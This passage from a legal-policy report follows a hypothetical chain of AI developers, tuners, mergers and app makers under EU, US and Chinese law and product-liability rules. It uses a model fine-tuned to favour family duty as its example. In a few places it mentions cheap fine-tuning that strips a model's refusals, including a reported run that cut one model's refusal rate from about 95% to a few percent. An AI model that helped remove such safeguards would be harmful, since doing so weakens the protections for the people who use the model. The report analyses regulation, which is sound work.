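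If B were above the threshold, it would have to describe the 60,000 pairs and how it obtained them. The fields in the documentation forms, covered in a later section, determine whether that description must include the instruction to the judge.

If a modification falls below the threshold for making the tuner a new provider, perhaps nobody has to document it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for such a modification. Orrick argues that tuning could undermine the Act's aim of transparency if no one updates the model's documentation.

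The gap looks odd because developers who tune their own models face a stricter rule. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of that model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout. If Lab A had trained its model on the family-first pairs itself, it would have had to record the change, however little compute it used, unless it qualified for the open-source exemption. When B trains the model on the same pairs, A doesn't have to record the change because it didn't make it, and B doesn't have to because the change was too small.

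B downloaded the weights, so B is the party that modified the model. If B had instead tuned the model through Lab A's online service, without holding the weights, A might count as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights would be an important factor.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts even full providers from producing either set of technical documents and from appointing an EU representative if their models are free and open-source and don't have systemic risk. The weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model must be public. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because an open licence reveals little about that data.

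Google's Gemma 4 has the right kind of licence, Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama licences probably don't qualify, because they set special terms for very large companies and the Commission rules out restrictions based on the number of users.

Lab A could also lose the exemption because of its acceptable use policy. In the Commission's view, a licence should generally permit any use, but may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to plan attacks should be acceptable, but a general ban on sexually explicit writing would be harder to justify. A clause forbidding tuners to alter the model's views on family life would almost certainly disqualify Lab A, because everyone must be free to modify the model. Lab A therefore probably can't keep the exemption if it tries to control B's values through the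 licence.

Keeping a list of downloaders carries a similar risk. The Commission treats requiring personal data for access like charging a fee, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. If Lab A gates its model on Hugging Face and collects names to trace derivatives, it may lose the exemption.

If the law made B a provider and B released its model under Apache 2.0, B would owe only the copyright policy and the summary of its training content. This weakens the argument that a lower threshold would overwhelm small tuners with paperwork.

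### The case against counting FLOP

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) draw on their work in legal compliance to argue that the threshold misses changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. They add that tuners may struggle to estimate the compute, especially when the original developer tells them little. They recommend that cautious companies document every modification, whether or not the law requires it.

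Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2025), whose scheme Endal and colleagues summarise, look at the kind of change instead. They count fine-tuning as substantial, along with distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output), jailbreaking a model by manipulating its parameters, and changing its core architecture. Changes that don't affect a model's risks, architecture or purpose are likely to be insubstantial. Under this scheme, B's run would count as substantial whatever it cost.

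The critics are right on the facts. Bhatia and colleagues sharply shifted a small Llama model's stance on immigration with less than a sixth as many pairs as B has. A change like that uses too little compute to reach any threshold near a third of pretraining compute.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. It chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate, and it accepts errors of up to 30%. Modifications above the threshold also usually involve a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a training summary useful. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold now, describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, and may change it as technology and the market develop.

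Simplicity matters a lot in a rule that hobbyists have to apply to themselves. A test of behaviour would require agreed questions and an agreed grader. Hacker and Holweg's approach needs neither, but it could turn the makers of many of Gemma's 100,000 variants into providers. The Commission would then have to supervise a great many parties, even though most of their changes are harmless.

But replacing compute with a better measure wouldn't be enough to cover B, because a change of values isn't among the three kinds of change that the Commission set out to detect. Critics who want B to document its pairs would have to add a fourth kind. The case for a better proxy is stronger for models with systemic risk. Someone who uses little compute to train such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could significantly change its systemic risk. That person could become a provider with the full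 set of safety duties under the guidelines, but not under the more rigid wording.

### High-risk systems and Article 25

The Act classifies some uses of finished AI systems as high-risk, regardless of compute. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example from education. D's app probably isn't high-risk if it only answers homework questions, but it probably is if it also marks essays for a school, because the Act's list includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned.

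D develops the app and sells it under its own name, so D is the provider of the system from the start. Article 25 determines when somebody else takes over that role. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* covers a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* adds anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

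A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't foresee it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Suppose a reseller trains D's essay marker on a few thousand pairs that reward praise of family duty. If the training makes the marker unfair to some pupils, it may count as a substantial modification and make the reseller the provider of the whole system, after spending less than $50 on computing. A school could become a provider without retraining anything if it used D's homework helper to score entrance exams.

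D would then no longer be the provider of that system but would have to help the new provider. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires D to supply the necessary technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. In the school's case, D can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn the homework helper into a high-risk system.

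Article 25 also comes closer than the one-third rule to making C disclose something. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model for it must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means that D can't build an essay marker on C's merge without a written agreement with C, who may be an anonymous account on a hub. It isn't clear that B, whose model went into C's merge, "supplies" a model to D.

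D will need B's information anyway. The training data behind a high-risk system must meet quality criteria, including checks for bias, and D can't easily show that the 60,000 pairs meet them without seeing the pairs. D may therefore choose a model from a company that will sign an agreement and answer questions, rather than an undocumented derivative whose maker has broken no rule.

The Commission also treats D as the provider of the model itself if Lab A clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, but D builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway. D could then have to document training it had no part in.

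### The delay, and the ban that has just begun

None of the duties in Article 25 applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains, they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for education, from December 2, 2027. They will apply to systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. If D puts an essay marker on the market before December 2, 2027, the rules will apply to it only once D significantly changes its design. But if D intends it for public authorities, which probably include state schools, D must comply by August 2, 2030.

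The Omnibus also created a ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may put a system on the market if it is intended to make such material. The ban also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the material.

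The ban has no compute threshold. If B retrained an image model to make such pictures and offered it through a website, the ban would apply to B however little compute it used. It is less certain that the ban would apply if B uploaded only the weights, because the ban covers systems, and a model normally needs other components, such as an interface, to become one.

The ban on systems without adequate safeguards applies when someone can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", but the law leaves open what counts as significant. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists refusal training among the possible safeguards and says regulators should consider how a provider released its system, including whether it was open source. If a $50 tuning run that removes the refusals counts as a significant modification, Lab A can rely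 on refusal training. If it doesn't, refusal training alone gives Lab A little protection, and the lab may have to remove the relevant images from its training data. The better reading is probably that retraining is significant and typing a clever prompt isn't, but cheap tuning services make that distinction harder to defend every year.

Lawmakers are unlikely to ban B's values in the same way, because they agreed that such images are intolerable but have no similar agreement about marriage advice.

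### Who can enforce the rules now

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and have models withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will presumably concentrate on the most powerful ones.

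The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as soon as practical experience, court decisions or market changes require it, and it may amend or withdraw them. It must also issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and these could clarify whether the maker of a merged model on a hub counts as a supplier.

The pupil's school would generally have to take a complaint about D's app to a national authority, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems on very large platforms. National preparations are behind schedule. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The authority could check whether D tells pupils that they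 are talking to an AI, a duty that took effect in August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It would have more trouble finding a rule against the advice itself.

D could also complain to the AI Office about Lab A if A owed it documentation and failed to supply it, since companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider. D couldn't use a complaint to obtain B's preference data, because B isn't a provider.

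## What do American and Chinese rules require?

The EU AI Act doesn't require B to document its 60,000 pairs, but a 2024 California law probably requires it to publish a short description of them. Most American AI rules come from the states. These state rules require documents or risk management, and none addresses what a model favours. The US federal government does have a rule about the values of the language models it buys, and China has its own rules about the values of models in services offered to the Chinese public.

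### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system available to Californians, paid or free. The duty began on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies an artificial intelligence system or service" for the public. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

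Foley's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), a law firm's guide, interprets California's training-data disclosure law as covering people who fine-tune somebody else's model. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law also has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight releases.

B could object that a file of weights isn't a "system or service", because nobody can use it without other software. It could also argue that a model with new opinions about marriage performs the same tasks as before. That argument works under the EU's test but is weaker in California, because "performance" can easily include which answer a model gives and the statute mentions fine-tuning. If B's training raises the number of answers that favour deference from 20 in 100 to 80, a court could reasonably call the change material.

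The description must cover 12 topics. Half of them bear on preference data, and B could deal with those in a few words:

| Topic in the statute | What B might post | What readers would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | "Our own prompts, with AI-written answers" | Which AI wrote the answers |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | "Improves advice on family questions" | Which advice B considers better |
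| Number of data points | "50,000 to 100,000" | What the pairs contain |
| Types of labels | "Chosen and rejected" | The rule for choosing |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "Removed duplicates and unclear verdicts" | Which pairs B threw away |
| Whether B used synthetic data generation | "Yes" | Who or what judged the answers |

The remaining topics are intellectual property, purchases and licences, personal information, aggregate consumer information, and the dates of collection and first use. The list isn't exhaustive, so California could ask for more, but the statute requires only a "high-level summary". It doesn't mention a judge, and it defines synthetic data generation as creating artificial data from seed data. If people had written B's answers and an AI had only chosen between them, B might truthfully answer "no" about synthetic data.

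Large companies have set a low standard for detail. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under broad headings, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names broad groups. A volunteer who copied either company's approach would tell D almost nothing about family duty.

The law is even less helpful further along the chain. Each developer has to describe only the data it used itself, though the law counts testing and validating as training. Suppose D tests C's merged model on 500 homework questions before launch. If D counts as the developer of its app, its web page must describe those questions but can leave out B's 60,000 pairs. C would have to describe only the data it used to test the merge, if any. No one has to link to the previous developer's page, so the school would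 find B's description only if it already knew about B.

Complying can be difficult for old derivatives. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* warns that compiling the information afterwards can be time-consuming, especially if the developer didn't keep or properly document its data. The law firm also notes that the statute has no trade secret exemption, which could matter more to D than to three volunteers.

### The challenge from xAI

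AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it. Popular AI also reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money for monitoring and enforcement.

xAI is asking the federal courts to stop the state. xAI argued in its motion that the law is too vague and therefore unconstitutional for everyone. It also argued that the law, as applied to xAI, violates free speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law temporarily on March 4, 2026. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which receives less constitutional protection than other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it would probably win.

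The federal appeals court for the western states heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remains in force. A ruling that the law is too vague could free both xAI and B from that duty, but one confined to xAI's trade secrets would help B little.

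California defends the summaries as factual product information that can help people assess where a system's biases come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supports the law, and argues in its brief that transparency laws can break up the large companies' monopoly on information about their systems (summarised in the Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

These arguments apply better to xAI than to B. If B really has nothing to sell, it is harder to call its model card commercial speech. A law that required B to publish its instruction to the judge would make B disclose a fact about how it made the model, but also its opinion about family life. Courts are usually reluctant to let a state force people to declare their opinions. California may therefore find it easier to demand such a document from D, which sells a product to schools, than from B, which wrote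 it.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers only the largest models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Lab A's model took 7.2×10²³ operations, about 1/139 of the threshold. B's run took about 4×10¹⁸, or one 25-millionth of the threshold.

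Because later training counts, a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to tuning. But this doesn't necessarily make an outside tuner responsible. The statute defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. If one company releases a model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and another adds 2×10²⁵, the finished model is above the threshold at 1.1×10²⁶. But neither company has used the required amount itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer.

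The law would be a poor fit for B even without a threshold, because it is meant to prevent catastrophes, not one-sided advice about marriage. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the catastrophes it covers include contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, causing $1 billion in damage, or giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction.

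New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The first version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, so it covers neither A's model nor B's.

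New York's regulator may have more freedom than California's to change the details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules. But the department would have to interpret a law on frontier models very broadly to cover a derivative with 8 billion parameters.

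### Colorado's new law

Colorado used to have the American rule best suited to small but consequential changes. Its 2024 AI Act counted anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. A deliberate change qualified if it created "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination", regardless of how much compute it used. If training on B's pairs had led a school's admissions software to mark down girls who wrote about leaving home, B might have become a developer after a $40 training run.

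The Colorado AI Act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law still requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers some rights, but only where a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision.

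Education is one of the areas the law covers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the law applies to tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or classifications. D's app makes no decision about a pupil when it advises her to respect her parents' wishes. If a school used D's essay marker to decide whom to admit, D would probably have duties under the law. The law is unlikely to cover B's model, because it is a general text model on a public hub and B has probably never supplied anyone with a tool for making decisions.

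Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, to adopt rules on the disclosures it requires. xAI has also challenged Colorado's legislation, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected that the pending case could delay the new law. The attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the 2024 Act while its replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

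### Federal pressure on the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards. The order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides it, or a court would have to strike it down.

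Congress has considered several such statutes. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* California's AB 2013 therefore remains the most useful state law for learning about B's data, at least until the appeals court rules.

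### Neutrality for models the US government buys

A separate executive order from July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, does address a model's values. Large language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

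Under the exception to the neutrality principle, the government can buy a model that takes a side if users ask it to, or if they can easily see that it does. In effect, vendors can sell the government a model that has leanings as long as they disclose them.

The principle may also be hard to apply evenly. It is worded generally, but the order's examples of ideology come from one side of American politics. The leading example is diversity, equity and inclusion, along with ideas such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. An official who followed the examples might overlook B's family-first model, while one who followed the general wording could object to it as easily as to a model that always favoured independence.

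The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued guidance in December 2025 in a memorandum numbered M-26-04. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to bring their purchasing policies into line with it. At a minimum, they should obtain four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- instructions and other resources for users
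- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that needs more can ask about training before and after release, the system prompt, tests for bias, and changes that other companies made to the model. Under the order, the budget office must avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data where it can. D could meet the minimum with a model card that gives little detail, as many cards on hubs do. An agency that asked about post-training could find B's instruction to the judge, but only if D had obtained it.

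Most schools are not federal buyers, so the order doesn't usually apply to D. But the Department of Defense runs schools for the children of military families. If D sold its app to one of these schools, D would be the vendor, and the contract would have to include the two principles. The duties come with the contract, whoever trained the model, so they would apply even though D was only reselling a derivative. The memorandum does let agencies adjust their questions for resellers, who may know less about a model than its developer.

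If the school found that the app favoured family duty without telling pupils, D could argue that it hadn't intentionally encoded anything, since B had done so without D's knowledge. This argument has some force because the order refers to what developers intend. Still, D risks losing the contract, and under the order a vendor that fails to correct a breach must pay the cost of removing the model. It would be simpler for D to state in the app that the tutor gives great weight to parents' wishes, but D would first have to know that it does.

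B has no contract with the government, so it has no duty under the order. The order might still affect B indirectly, because if D hoped to win federal contracts, it would have a commercial reason to ask B about the pairs, or to choose another model when B didn't reply.

### China's rules for public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* go much further. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in 2023, and they took effect on August 15 that year. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. It also requires measures to prevent discrimination when choosing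 training data and when designing and optimising models.

The official list of core values has 12 entries, including patriotism, harmony, equality and freedom. Family duty isn't one of them, though it fits well with harmony. An app that pressed family duty too hard might break a different rule, the ban in China's Civil Code on interfering with the freedom to marry. The measures don't specify which of two lawful views on marriage a model should favour, but they give officials a broad basis for objecting to either.

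Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface. The measures apply when the service is available to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to people who develop the technology without offering such a service. If D sold its homework app in China, it would be a provider. B only uploads weights, so it would probably not be one, but it could become one by adding a public chat page for Chinese users.

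Article 9 makes the provider responsible for generated content as if the provider had produced it. If D discovered illegal answers, Article 14 would require it to stop them, report them to the authorities and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. D could then end up preference-tuning C's merge to comply, even though it had never planned to train anything. That training might count as a substantial modification under California's law if D offered the same model there.

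The Chinese rules on data annotation (the labelling of training data) come closest to covering the document missing from B's chain. Article 8 requires a provider that labels data during development to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy and train its annotators. Article 19 requires the provider to explain its labelling rules and the source, scale and types of its training data when inspected. B's instruction to favour family duty is effectively a labelling rule. But regulators mostly had human annotators in mind when they wrote the measures, which don't mention AI judges. A separate national standard on annotation, which a later section covers, is more detailed.

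These duties also fall on D, which didn't label the pairs. An inspector could ask D for B's labelling rules, and D could truthfully reply that it never had them. That answer might satisfy a court concerned only with fault, but it would be unlikely to satisfy an inspector who could order D to change or withdraw the service. Even if D obtained the rules, it would explain them to the authorities, and parents might not see them.

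### Filing a service built on someone else's model

Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have interpreted this broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set out what to test before filing. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of socialist core values. It also had to show that its model refused at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer. The second group included questions about China's political system, culture and history, so a model couldn't pass by avoiding politics altogether. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

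This is a test of a model's values. The state chooses the question topics and decides which answers are acceptable. It solves a problem that the EU avoided by counting FLOP, but few governments elsewhere could adopt it without deciding which political opinions a model may express.

D's obligations depend on how it uses the model. An app that directly calls a model its developer has already filed, such as Alibaba's Qwen, normally needs only a simpler registration with the local CAC office. A company that tunes an open-weight model and runs it for the public normally has to make its own filing. This would probably apply to D if it ran C's merge on its own servers. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 apps.

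TC260-003 also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed in China. If officials applied that requirement to D, and Lab A were an American company that had never filed anything there, D couldn't lawfully use any descendant of A's model, however carefully B had tuned it.

The CAC also tells services to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's information page. A Chinese parent could therefore learn more about the model behind a homework app than an American parent. The number would identify the filed model and its provider, but the parent would not see B's name, even if that model was built on B's work.

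### Chinese models in American products

China's measures cover only services offered to the public in China, but people elsewhere can use a model's weights once they are released. A developer that trains one model for both the Chinese market and a global model-sharing hub is likely to release a model with the same leanings everywhere. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case so far, since its refusals reached people who had never used a Chinese service.

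Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the US House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, issued a joint report on this problem in November 2026 after a seven-month investigation (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). In the foreword, they warn that a company can download a model once, change it, rename it and build it into other products. They add that those products can inherit the original model's behaviour while nobody discloses where the model came from (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

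Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings on three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, including a fine-tuned one that summarises about 250,000 cases and calls a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, and told the committees that replacing one could take up to six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised Moonshot's model.

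In the roughly 20 pages of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law. An American company can still tune a Chinese model and sell the result to other businesses under its own name without telling them where the model came from. If the public uses the system, AB 2013 may require the company to describe its own training data.

The committees want to change this with 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Meanwhile, Trump administration officials had discussed a lighter measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use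 Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

Two proposals would go further, though neither had become law by October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 covers purchases and use by the Department of Defense. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that Section 1651 would also restrict "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

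Under the Senate's Section 1651, the test would be whether enough of the original model remains, whereas the European Commission asks whether a tuner has changed enough of it to become its provider. B's training run was so small that A stays responsible for the model under the Commission's rule, and a Chinese model tuned that lightly would still count as Chinese under the Senate's. C's merge could be restricted because of its other parent, even if Labs A and B were both American. It is less clear what would happen if only B's judge were a restricted model. The judge's verdicts shaped the weights, but B didn't train on its answers, and the word "substantially" leaves room for argument.

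A ban based on a model's ancestry applies regardless of how the model was later tuned. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen for "safety, accuracy and neutrality". Even if that retraining succeeded, Section 1651 would still restrict the model. It would also restrict R1 1776, which Perplexity made to remove Chinese censorship. An American model tuned to repeat Beijing's positions would remain available, provided no restricted model had contributed to it.

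The committees can reasonably reply that testing a derivative may not reveal everything it inherited. They conclude that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Rager and colleagues' work on Perplexity's model supports this, because a compressed copy refused questions that the full version answered. But the committees' own evidence also shows how much a tuner can change. By their account, someone cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A buyer who cares about what a model says therefore has good reason to test it more thoroughly if it descends from a Chinese one, but knowing its ancestry is a poor substitute for testing.

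None of these proposals would necessarily reveal B's preference data. A bill of materials could list Lab A's model, B's derivative and C's merge, so D would know more than it does now. Whoever wrote the standard would decide whether it also listed the judge and its instruction. The administration's proposal would reveal less. Parents who saw a notice that an app uses Qwen would learn which company trained the original model, and many would probably assume that this company had also decided what the app says about marriage.

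### Who falls outside these rules

If D sells the app only to ordinary American schools, and all the models in the chain are American, no rule described here addresses the advice on marriage. AB 2013 probably applies to A, B and D, and perhaps to C, but each of them only has to describe data it used itself. B may also be hard to find, because it is three people using pseudonyms, possibly in another country. California's attorney general would have to identify them to make them publish a paragraph about their dataset, which would be a poor use of the office's money.

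The hub has no duty under AB 2013 if it only stores the files, because it hasn't designed or modified the model. The California AI Transparency Act's rule for hosting platforms isn't aimed at text models. The federal procurement order doesn't apply to a hub that sells nothing to the government, and China's measures don't apply to one that offers no generative service to the Chinese public.

The company whose model judged B's pairs is even further removed. It may have to publish a summary of its own training data, but it doesn't have to give anyone an account of the 60,000 verdicts. It may not know that it is connected to a homework app unless it examines how customers use its service. If B ran an open-weight judge on its own computer, the company has no way of knowing about the connection.

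## Who pays when a derivative causes harm, and who should?

A regulator can fine D or order it to withdraw the app, but neither step compensates the pupil. For that, she has to rely on liability law.

Suppose she is 16, her relatives are pressing her to marry, and over several evenings D's app tells her that defying her parents should be a last resort. She cancels an appointment with a counsellor. Her relatives force her to marry, and a doctor later diagnoses post-traumatic stress disorder. Her therapy costs €20,000. B's model gives this kind of advice in 80 of 100 answers and A's model does so in 20, so the advice reflects B's norms.

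### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud.

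Liability is strict, so a manufacturer has to pay even if it took every care. The pupil must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can reasonably expect. The court considers foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, including the predictable behaviour of children. An unsafe app is still defective if it carries a warning that "AI can make mistakes".

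The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the pupil's claim depends on her diagnosis. She has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market.

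As published, the new directive applies to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the old law still covers those marketed before that date. Read literally, this wording left products launched on 9 December under neither law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports a correction that changes the start to "after December 8". If D launched its app in 2025, the old law applies to it. But a product substantially changed by a software update counts as new, so D may come under the new rules if it switches to C's merge in January 2027.

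Each member state has to pass its own law by December 9, 2026. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an earlier stage and five with no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. On December 4, Januschewsky found no government bill in Austria's parliament. The delay matters because private companies normally have no duties under a directive until a national law imposes them. A pupil in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

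### Is advice a product?

D's best defence is in the directive's preamble, which excludes information from the definition of a product, so liability doesn't extend to the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. A reader was injured after following a health column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. In the United States, a federal appeals court decided *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* the same way in 1991, after two people became seriously ill from mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia.

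The pupil can reply that nobody wrote the app's answer in advance. The software produced it by running, and according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". Her case would probably be stronger if her lawyers argued that an app for children should recognise when a child describes coercion and direct her to help, rather than attacking the opinion itself. The defect would then be the missing safeguard, and B's norms would help explain why the app failed her. But the Court of Justice has yet to decide how to distinguish information from software.

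### Which parties count as manufacturers

D's liability is the easiest to establish because it made the app, put its name on it and chose the model inside it. D is liable for defective components it integrated, and no contract can limit what it owes the pupil, so the disclaimers in the chain's licences don't affect her claim. If the defect contributed to the injury, wrongdoing by others, including the relatives, doesn't reduce what D owes her.

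D can escape liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence should fail here, because a few hundred questions about family life would have revealed the defect. The defence would be more plausible for a hidden trait like those that models acquired from lists of random numbers. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

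The maker of a defective component is liable alongside D. Intangible items count as components, so C's merge qualifies, and B's model within it probably does too. But B and C are each liable only if they supplied their models in the course of a commercial activity. If B is three volunteers, the directive doesn't apply to them. Under the preamble, which describes almost exactly this chain, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the software's developer can't.

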